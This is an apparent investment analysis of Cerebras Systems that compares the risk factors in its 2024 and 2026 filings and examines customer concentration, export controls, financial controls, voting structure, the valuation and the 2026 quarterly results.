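The length of the risk section is a poor guide to how much risk Cerebras faces. The section grew from 44 pages in the June 2024 draft to 57 in the 2026 prospectus, but some of the added text covers new AI laws and policies that affect many technology companies.

In the 2024 *Risk Factors*, Cerebras discussed the possible government review of G42's share purchase about 40 pages in, as an example in a warning that new shares would dilute existing owners. That review then delayed the IPO, so a warning's position can also be a poor guide to its importance. Wording can also change when the risk doesn't. In 2024 Cerebras named Feldman as critical to the company, while in 2026 it mentioned only its co-founders and senior managers, although Feldman was still chief executive.

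Statements about past events are better evidence, because a company may be misleading investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Several of Cerebras's warnings changed from describing possible events to reporting actual ones. In 2024 it wrote that it might face lawsuits over the use of copyrighted material to train AI models, and in 2026 it reported that it was facing such suits. It also disclosed in 2026 that it had given customers credits or refunds after service interruptions, that some suppliers had failed to deliver, and that tariffs and rising energy prices had increased its costs.

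### What changed between the filings

The table below sorts the main risks into four groups. "Removed or reduced" means the specific danger had largely passed by 2026. "Carried over" means the risk remained in a similar form. "Rewritten" means Cerebras substantially changed its description of a risk it already faced. "New" covers risks that Cerebras did not mention in 2024 or mentioned only in general terms.

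| Group | Risk | September 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed or reduced | Review of G42's share purchase | The US government could block the purchase | Cerebras had announced clearance in March 2025 |
| Carried over | Few customers | G42 supplied 87% of revenue in the first half of 2024 | MBZUAI and G42 supplied 86% of revenue in 2025 |
| Carried over | Dependence on the UAE | One customer there supplied most revenue | Two customers there supplied most revenue, and there was a war in the region |
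| Carried over | Export licences | Licence for the CS-2 only | Licences for the CS-2, CS-3 and CS-4, with strict conditions |
| Carried over | TSMC and other sole suppliers | No long-term commitment from TSMC | No long-term commitment from TSMC |
| Carried over | Weak financial controls | Two material weaknesses, for 2022 and 2023 | The same two, for 2024 and 2025 |
| Carried over | History of losses | $728.2 million in accumulated losses | $905.3 million in accumulated losses |
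| Rewritten | Customer concentration | Names only G42 | Names OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and AWS, and adds Cerebras's own failure to perform |
| New | Late delivery of capacity | General penalties for late delivery | OpenAI can end all or part of its contract |
| New | Early repayment of a customer's loan | Possible refunds of customers' advances | Cerebras may have to repay OpenAI's $1 billion loan at once |
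| New | Exclusivity | No such warning | Cerebras can't sell certain products to some customers' named competitors |
| New | Data-centre commitments | Brief mention of leases it might be unable to end | Long leases, guarantees and large termination fees |
| New | Voting control | One vote for each voting share | Class B shares hold about 99.2% of votes |

The order of the first few warnings also changed. Companies tend to list their main concerns first, though no rule requires it. In 2024 the warning about export rules came fifth, directly after the one about dependence on G42. In 2026 the fifth to eighth warnings all concerned cloud services and data centres, and the warning about export rules came about 30 pages later.

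### Four names in place of one

In its 2024 risk factors, Cerebras warned that it got most of its revenue "from one customer, G42". In the 2026 version, it listed OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and AWS as significant customers. Its revenue was less diversified than that list suggests, since only G42 and MBZUAI were large sources of revenue in 2025. Cerebras included OpenAI and AWS because of what they might buy later.

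Cerebras's receivables, the money its customers owed it, were just as concentrated. MBZUAI owed 77.9% of the total at the end of 2025, and G42 had owed 91.0% a year earlier. Cerebras also disclosed that accounting rules treat G42 and MBZUAI as related parties of each other, so a problem at one could easily affect both.

Cerebras's dependence on the UAE carried a greater security risk by 2026. In 2024 the company mentioned political instability and protests in the Middle East. By May 2026 it was warning that a war there could endanger local infrastructure and operations, and it had its own employees in the UAE.

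In 2026, Cerebras kept its earlier warnings about what a large customer might do. The most important risk it added was its own "failure to meet our obligations" to OpenAI.

### Export controls on sales to the UAE

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, enforces limits on the technology that American companies can export. Since October 2023, exporters have needed its permission to send certain advanced chips, and machines containing them, to many countries, including the UAE. The rule also covers buyers elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

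In September 2024 Cerebras had a licence to export CS-2 machines to G42 in the UAE. The licence had little practical value because Cerebras had already stopped selling the CS-2, and it did not cover the newer CS-3. All of G42's orders were also for sites in the United States.

By May 2026 Cerebras had licences to export the CS-2, the CS-3 and the CS-4 to G42 and MBZUAI, though it did not unveil the CS-4 until August. This was an improvement, because Cerebras could now send its current machine and the next one to its two largest customers, both in the UAE.

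The licences require Cerebras and its customers to follow strict security rules to keep others from obtaining or misusing the technology. If either breaks those rules, the government may revoke a licence, even after Cerebras has built the machines. Cerebras would then lose the sale, but it could probably use the machines in its own cloud, which was short of capacity in 2026. Losing a licence would therefore do less harm to Cerebras than to a company that only sold hardware.

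The export rules were unsettled. In January 2025 BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide system for controlling exports of AI chips. It later announced that it would not enforce the framework and would write new rules. Cerebras said in the prospectus that the details of the new rules were not yet available, so investors could not tell which rules would apply to later orders.

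Controls on rented computing could matter more to Cerebras as its cloud business grows. In January 2024 BIS proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those who train large AI models. Cerebras listed this proposal as a risk in both filings. In 2026 it added the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to people who use controlled chips over the internet. Such a law could restrict foreign customers' use of Cerebras machines located in the United States.

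In 2024 Cerebras also told investors that export rules had not yet harmed its business in the UAE or elsewhere. In 2026 it dropped that statement from the matching passage and wrote that licences for some regions had historically been difficult to obtain. The omission doesn't prove that Cerebras had lost any sales because of the rules, but the company relied more on licences in 2026 than in 2024, when all of G42's machines were staying in the United States.

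### TSMC and the other sole suppliers

Cerebras depends on TSMC for every wafer it uses. The two companies worked together on the processes for making a wafer-sized chip, so a new manufacturer would have to develop its own processes before it could produce Cerebras's design. Cerebras also relies on a single supplier for each of several other components.

In both filings, Cerebras disclosed that it had no formal long-term supply commitment from TSMC. It buys wafers through individual purchase orders, and TSMC could cut deliveries at short notice, raise prices or favour larger customers. Cerebras also has to order wafers long before it knows how many machines it will need, and the number of usable chips it gets from those wafers varies.

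Nvidia, Cerebras's main competitor, also relies on TSMC, so a war or earthquake in Taiwan would hurt both companies. Cerebras is more exposed than Nvidia to an ordinary wafer shortage because it is a much smaller customer. By August 2026 it had secured the wafers it needed, which reduced the immediate danger of a shortage.

A supply delay could hurt Cerebras more in 2026 than in 2024. In late 2023, a supplier's late shipments delayed a delivery to one customer, but Cerebras still met its contract. Under the OpenAI contract, Cerebras could lose part of its largest order after a long delay. A natural disaster might legally excuse the supplier's late delivery but not Cerebras's.

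### Financial controls and losses

A material weakness is a flaw in a company's financial checks that creates a reasonable possibility of a significant error going unnoticed in its accounts. In 2024 Cerebras disclosed two, covering 2022 and 2023:

- It had too few people with the expertise to review its accounts on time and apply accounting rules to revenue, inventory and the administration of its shares.
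- It had poor controls over its computer systems and did not properly separate duties. Without that separation, the same employee may be able to make a change and approve it.

Cerebras had not fixed either weakness by the IPO. In the 2026 prospectus, it reported the same two weaknesses for 2024 and 2025, and added accounting for data-centre assets to the areas affected by the shortage of expertise. It had hired more accounting and finance staff, but it could not consider the weaknesses fixed until its new controls had worked for long enough and passed management's tests.

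Many young companies report material weaknesses before they go public, and a weakness doesn't mean that any particular figure is wrong. The problem matters at Cerebras because its accounts were becoming harder to prepare. It had to value customers' warrants, divide the price of some contracts between hardware and support, and account for a fast-growing number of data centres. Investors need reliable figures in these areas to judge whether the move into cloud services is working.

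A formal assessment of Cerebras's controls over financial reporting may not be available until early 2028. Management must report on the controls starting with the company's second annual report, which should cover 2027. An outside auditor must also assess them once Cerebras stops being an "emerging growth company", a status that exempts newly listed companies from some rules. Cerebras will probably lose that status at the end of 2027 because of its size.

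Both filings also list Cerebras's history of losses as a risk, although the company reported a net profit of $237.8 million for 2025. That profit included a $363.3 million accounting gain connected with the agreement to sell shares to G42. Excluding that gain and employees' stock-based pay, Cerebras lost $75.7 million, more than three times the $21.8 million it lost in 2024 on the same basis.

### Promises that Cerebras has to keep

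In 2024, Cerebras already faced smaller versions of most of the new risks in its 2026 filing, such as having to pay compensation for late deliveries and refund advance payments. The OpenAI contract combined similar risks on a much larger scale.

Cerebras had little experience of the work this contract required. It began its first substantial expansion of data centres in 2025. Its staff grew from about 400 in September 2024 to 708 at the end of 2025, so it also had many new employees to train and manage.

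Cerebras also relied on inexperienced builders. It warned that demand for data centres was so high that many developers had not shown they could handle every stage of a project. It had already been in costly disputes with some data-centre providers. A provider that finishes late may owe Cerebras a penalty, but the penalty might not cover what Cerebras owes its own customers.

Falling demand could be as damaging as late construction, because many of the cloud customers meant to use the leased space are start-ups that may fail. In 2024, Cerebras warned only briefly that a downturn could leave it with unused machines and leases it couldn't end.

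The 2026 filing warned about exclusivity terms, which the 2024 warnings did not mention. Some of Cerebras's contracts, including the one with OpenAI, restrict it from working with certain named competitors of the customer or selling them certain products. Cerebras did not publish the names. These terms could make it harder for Cerebras to reduce its dependence on OpenAI, because OpenAI's rivals are among the companies best able to place orders of a similar size. The later agreement with Microsoft shows that Cerebras could still sell to at least some large technology companies.

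### Who controls the votes

Cerebras's 2024 plan gave every voting share one vote. The company later added Class B shares, which carry 20 votes each. Holders can convert each Class B share into one Class A share at any time.

If the 30 million shares sold in the IPO were the only Class A shares, the 99.2% figure would imply a total of roughly 3.75 billion votes. About 186 million Class B shares would carry 3.72 billion of them. Cerebras had about 223 million shares outstanding after the IPO, so nearly all the pre-IPO shares were probably Class B. IPO buyers therefore paid $5.55 billion for about 13% of the company and less than 1% of the votes.

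Early investors also hold many of the older shares, so the founders don't necessarily control Cerebras on their own. If all of Fidelity's 20.4 million shares were Class B, for example, it would have about 11% of the votes.

Control could become more concentrated over time. Investors must convert Class B shares into Class A before selling them on Nasdaq, and conversion removes 19 of every 20 votes. If investment funds sell and the founders don't, the founders' share of the votes will rise even if they buy no more shares. On the estimate above, Class B holders would keep a majority of the votes as long as they held more than about 10 million Class B shares, which is less than 5% of the company. The extra votes could end sooner if the company's charter sets a limit.

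Public shareholders can't outvote the Class B holders on who sits on the board or whether to sell the company, so the Class B holders can block a hostile takeover. Cerebras had already planned other defences in 2024, but those would only have slowed a hostile buyer. According to *Risk Factors*, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, and ordinary shareholders would have no right to call a special meeting.

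The structure also limits the voting power of customers who own shares. If OpenAI earned its full warrant and converted all 33.4 million shares into Class A, it would have less than 1% of the votes.

### From government approval to delivery and financing

The risk to shareholders changed in kind more than it declined. In 2024, a government refusal could have cost Cerebras G42's $335 million and damaged relations with its main customer, but that uncertainty ended with the clearance NBC Miami reported in March 2025. The delivery risk will last much longer, because Cerebras has to keep installing capacity for OpenAI until the end of 2028.

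Financing became less urgent after the IPO raised far more than Cerebras owed OpenAI. The greater risk then was that Cerebras would spend the money on buildings and machines for a customer and then lose that customer.

Cerebras also still depended on Abu Dhabi. In 2024 a dispute between the United States and the UAE could have stopped G42's investment, blocked exports and cut off most of Cerebras's revenue. By 2026 the investment was no longer at risk, but customers in the UAE still accounted for nearly the same share of revenue in the most recent full year. The OpenAI contract could greatly reduce that share, but only if Cerebras delivers the capacity on time.

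## What investors were asked to value, and the results since

Buyers in the May 2026 IPO paid mainly for computing that Cerebras had not yet delivered. The OpenAI contract had produced no revenue by the end of 2025, but it made up most of the company's contracted sales.

### Two cases for the shares

In 2024 Cerebras was a fast-growing seller of machines with one main buyer, G42. Its revenue in the first half of that year was nearly 16 times what it had been a year earlier. It reportedly wanted a valuation of up to $8 billion, about 39 times its $206 million revenue for the 12 months to June 2024. Investors mostly had to judge whether G42 would keep buying, and the best sign that it would was its commitment to order $1.43 billion of products by March 2025.

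The 2026 IPO price valued Cerebras at 78 times its 2025 revenue, twice the 2024 multiple. Past sales could justify only a small part of that price, so investors had to judge whether Cerebras could build data centres fast enough and whether OpenAI could pay for them.

Cerebras earned only about a quarter of G42's $1.43 billion commitment over 2024 and 2025, which suggests that a customer's commitment is not a reliable guide to future revenue. Take-or-pay terms make OpenAI's commitment firmer, provided that Cerebras delivers on time.

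### The $24.6 billion backlog

At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion in remaining performance obligations, 48 times its revenue for the year. Two years earlier, its remaining obligations totaled $19.2 million.

In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the first-quarter report to the SEC, Cerebras attributes "a significant amount" of its backlog to OpenAI without giving a figure. OpenAI's contract is worth more than $20 billion, so it probably accounts for about four-fifths of the backlog. That estimate is rough because the backlog includes the data-centre costs OpenAI will reimburse for the first 250 megawatts but not for the other 500, which Cerebras can't yet predict.

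Cerebras expected to earn only about 15% of its backlog, or roughly $3.7 billion, in 2026 and 2027 combined. In November 2026 it forecast 2026 core revenue of $940 million to $960 million. If all of that revenue came from the backlog, Cerebras would have to earn about $2.7 billion from it in 2027, nearly three times as much.

The backlog includes some reimbursed costs that core revenue excludes, so core revenue in 2027 could be somewhat below $2.7 billion without any shortfall. But some of the 2026 revenue comes from orders that customers placed during the year. Those orders were not in the December backlog, so more of the $3.7 billion would remain for 2027.

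Accounts differ on the 2027 outlook Cerebras gave in August. Zhitong Finance reported that the company expected core revenue to more than double, while 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems Q2 2026* (2026) reported a plan to more than triple it. Only the higher forecast would roughly match the backlog schedule. If revenue doubled from the 2026 forecast, Cerebras would be about $850 million short of that schedule.

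The first-quarter report gives a weak sign that Cerebras may have pushed some deliveries back. At the end of March 2026 the backlog was $25.0 billion, and Cerebras expected to earn 16% of it, or about $4.0 billion, over the next 24 months. That was about $0.3 billion more than its 24-month estimate three months earlier. The increase should have been about $0.5 billion, because the new period drops a small quarter in early 2026 and adds what should be a much larger one in early 2028. However, Cerebras rounds the percentages, which could account for the difference.

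Cerebras expected to earn most of its backlog later, with 45% of the March total coming between April 2028 and March 2030 and the remaining 39%, or nearly $10 billion, after that. To deliver the computing, it had committed by the end of March to about $2.3 billion in lease payments for data centres that had not yet opened.

### Why the 2025 profit was not an operating profit

Cerebras reported net income of $237.8 million for 2025, but its operations lost $145.9 million. Most of the difference came from a one-off gain of $363.3 million on the agreement to sell shares to G42. Interest and other items, after tax, added about $20 million.

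In 2024, G42 agreed to buy Cerebras shares at about $14.66 each. As Cerebras became more valuable, its promise to sell at that price became more costly, and accounting rules can require a company to record such a promise as a liability. When the promise ends, the company removes the liability and records a gain, although it receives no cash.

The gain probably reversed an earlier loss of the same kind. Cerebras's accumulated losses grew by $415 million in six months, from $728.2 million at the end of June 2024 to $1,143.2 million at the end of December. Its ordinary business can't explain that increase, because its revenue for those months was about $154 million and its adjusted loss for all of 2024 was only $21.8 million. Combining the two years largely removes the distortion and gives a loss of about $244 million.

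Only $87.9 million of the 2025 profit counted as income for common shareholders. Preferred shareholders were entitled to part of any dividends, so accounting rules required Cerebras to assign them part of the profit when calculating earnings per share. All the preferred shares converted into common shares at the IPO, so this split should not affect later years.

The IPO price valued Cerebras at about 167 times its 2025 net income. That ratio is a poor measure of the business, because net income included a gain that won't recur and Cerebras had no operating profit.

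### What the offer price implied

The final price of $185 a share was 54% above the middle of the first range, $115 to $125.

Existing holders had about 185 million shares at the end of March, counting preferred shares, and Cerebras sold another 30 million in the IPO at $185 each. At that price, the roughly 215 million shares were worth about $39.8 billion. By 17 June there were 226.5 million shares, worth $41.9 billion at the same price. The number rose partly because the underwriting banks used their option to buy 4.5 million more shares and employees received shares that depended on the IPO.

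G42 was also a shareholder again. Cerebras reports that G42 exercised its December warrant in full in January 2026. The number of non-voting shares rose between March and June by exactly the number covered by G42's April warrant, so G42 had almost certainly exercised that one too.

A fully diluted valuation is higher because it also counts shares that Cerebras may have to issue later. OpenAI's warrant covers 33.4 million shares, employees held options on 27.2 million at the end of March, and Amazon's warrant covers 2.7 million. Adding these to the June count gives about 290 million shares, worth $53.6 billion at the IPO price, or 105 times 2025 revenue. This estimate is approximate because it doesn't subtract what employees and Amazon would pay Cerebras for their shares, and it leaves out stock awards that had not yet vested.

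Feldman and the chief technology officer can also receive up to 9 million shares between them. They earn a third when the company's average market value over 90 trading days reaches $75 billion, another third at $150 billion and the rest at $250 billion. Based on the number of shares outstanding in June, the first target requires a share price of about $331.

### Bulls and sceptics

Sacra reports that Morgan Stanley projects $8 billion in revenue for Cerebras in 2028, mainly from OpenAI. On that forecast, the IPO price valued the company at about five times 2028 revenue, which makes a multiple of 78 look less extreme. Morgan Stanley led the IPO and earned fees from it, so investors had reason to treat its projection with caution.

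The contracts signed by March 2026 would bring in an average of about $5.6 billion a year between April 2028 and March 2030, short of the $8 billion. Reimbursed costs on OpenAI's later capacity would fill some of the gap, but Cerebras would probably also need new customers or a larger order from OpenAI.

Analysts' forecasts for 2030 depend even more on contracts that don't yet exist. In June, S&P Global put the average revenue forecast at $832 million for 2026 and $19.7 billion for 2030, so revenue would have to more than double every year. If OpenAI took all 2 gigawatts and Cerebras had all of it in service, OpenAI would pay roughly $13 billion to $18 billion a year at the average price of its first 750 megawatts. To meet the 2030 forecast, Cerebras would still need at least $2 billion from other customers, about four times its total revenue in 2025.

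Nitin Kansal of S&P Global questioned whether the Wafer-Scale Engine would remain efficient as AI models grow. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs fast on Cerebras machines, which partly addresses this doubt, but its speed doesn't show how many machines each copy of the model needs or whether Cerebras can serve it at a good profit.

TechInsights's concerns about customer concentration and geopolitics don't depend on doubts about the technology. Cerebras could have the fastest chip for inference and still be a poor investment at $185 a share if OpenAI cancelled part of its order.

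### Three sets of results

Cerebras raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue in August and November. Its shares fell after the first two sets of results and rose after the third.

| Results published | Core revenue for the quarter | Forecast for 2026 core revenue | Backlog at the end of the quarter | First share-price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2026 | $191.3 million | $855–865 million | $25.0 billion | Down about 10% |
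| 12 August 2026 | $209.9 million | $880–890 million | $25.4 billion | Down almost 12% |
| 12 November 2026 | $230.9 million | $940–960 million | $26.1 billion | Up about 17% in late trading |

The June forecast reported by Converge Digest (2026) was already above the $832 million that analysts expected. According to MarketBeat, the shares had fallen 31% from their peak by 18 June but recovered to $227.34 just before the results. They dropped to $201.44 in late trading, still above the IPO price. Dina links this drop to the shortage of data-centre space and its effect on margins, so investors were apparently more worried about the cost of delivery than about demand.

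In August, many reports attributed a fall in Cerebras's share price to lower-than-expected revenue. Barchart's *Cerebras Stock Sinks 12% on Q2 Revenue Miss* (2026) compares reported revenue of $180 million with analysts' estimate of $194 million. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations* gives a larger fall, possibly measured at a low point during trading.

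The miss probably came from comparing two different measures. In November, analysts' estimate for the third quarter was $214.7 million, within Cerebras's forecast range for core revenue. Wheatley compared that estimate with core revenue of $230.9 million and found that Cerebras had beaten it, while 24/7 Wall St. compared the estimate with reported revenue of $210.8 million and found a miss. If the August estimate was also for core revenue, Cerebras beat it by 8%.

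Investors still had reasons to sell in August. Cerebras forecast almost no growth in core revenue for the third quarter, and reported hardware sales had fallen by half since the first quarter. A valuation of more than 70 times past revenue depends on rapid growth, so a flat quarter can hurt the share price even if the cause is a delayed building.

The second-quarter net loss was $450.5 million, according to Associated Press' *Cerebras* (2026), although the adjusted loss was only four cents a share. 24/7 Wall St. attributes most of the difference to $377 million in stock-based pay, which it calls a non-cash charge that doesn't change the direction of the business. The IPO triggered much of the charge, so one this large is unlikely to recur every quarter. However, the awards also required cash, because Cerebras spent $416 million of its IPO proceeds on taxes due when employees received their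 shares.

Stock-based pay remained high in the third quarter, at $155.1 million, and the net loss was 67 cents a share. Analysts had expected a loss of 14 cents, but their estimates probably excluded stock-based pay. The 67 cents must include it, although Wheatley describes the figure as a loss before such costs, because Cerebras's adjusted operating loss was only about $32 million, or roughly 14 cents a share. That loss was 14% of core revenue, smaller than the 23% to 25% the company had forecast.

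The November forecast was stronger evidence than either earnings comparison. Cerebras had earned $632 million in core revenue over nine months, and the forecast implied another $308 million to $328 million in the fourth quarter, at least a third more than in the third quarter. Most of the increase in the forecast came from higher expectations for the fourth quarter, since third-quarter revenue had exceeded the company's forecast by only about $16 million.

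Even so, fourth-quarter core revenue of $318 million would amount to about $1.3 billion over a full year, less than half of the $2.7 billion that the backlog schedule implies for 2027. The rest would have to come from new data centres and new customers such as Microsoft and AWS.

The backlog grew by $1.5 billion between December and September. Cerebras recorded $584 million in revenue in that period, so it may have signed as much as about $2.1 billion in new commitments. That is four times its 2025 revenue but about a tenth of the OpenAI contract. Feldman told analysts in November that the company was evaluating its financing options, according to Wheatley, although the IPO had raised $6.4 billion six months earlier.

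### Who supplied the revenue in 2026

The first-quarter report shows that the customer base had changed little by the time of the IPO. Cerebras calls its two largest customers A and B, but other details identify them as MBZUAI and G42. Customer A owed 78% of receivables at the end of 2025, the same share as MBZUAI in the prospectus. Customer B is a related party of Customer A, as G42 is of MBZUAI.

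| Customer | Share of revenue, first quarter of 2025 | Share of revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Revenue, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | 24% | 63% | About $122 million |
| G42 | 64% | 11% | About $21 million |
| OpenAI | None | 9% | $16.9 million |
| All others | 12% | 17% | About $33 million |

MBZUAI and G42 together accounted for 74% of revenue, down from 88% a year earlier and 86% for all of 2025. Their combined spending rose by almost two-thirds, but other customers' spending grew faster.

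Cerebras's breakdown of revenue by region gives a different impression because it uses customers' billing addresses. It lists $70.1 million, or 36% of the total, as coming from the United States. MBZUAI alone accounts for nearly all the revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so Cerebras must send most of G42's bills to an American address. Excluding G42, revenue from the United States was about $49 million.

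The smaller customers provide the best evidence of wider demand. Revenue from them, excluding OpenAI, rose from about $12 million to about $33 million in a year. The increase supports Cerebras's claim that more companies were buying its products, although one quarter could include an unusually large machine order. Together, these customers still spent about one-fourth as much as MBZUAI.

OpenAI's first payments brought Cerebras little or no new cash. During the quarter, Cerebras credited $21.6 million of OpenAI's bills against its loan from OpenAI, more than the $16.9 million in revenue it recorded from OpenAI. It also recorded $18.9 million in non-cash interest, because accounting rules treat OpenAI's early funding as a form of credit. Cerebras will add this interest to its revenue as it delivers the computing, so its future revenue from OpenAI will be higher than the cash OpenAI pays.

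OpenAI's share of revenue probably rose quickly after March. Revenue from cloud and other services increased by $43 million in the second quarter. If OpenAI supplied the whole increase, revenue from OpenAI reached about $60 million, a third of the total. Reimbursed data-centre costs, which probably come mostly from OpenAI, were about 3.5 times as high in the second quarter as in the first. If revenue from OpenAI grew at the same rate, it would also have reached about $60 million.

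The same approach gives a rough estimate for Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI and G42. If they bought all the hardware and kept spending the same amount on services, they supplied about half of reported revenue in both the second and third quarters. They and OpenAI together would still have supplied about four-fifths.
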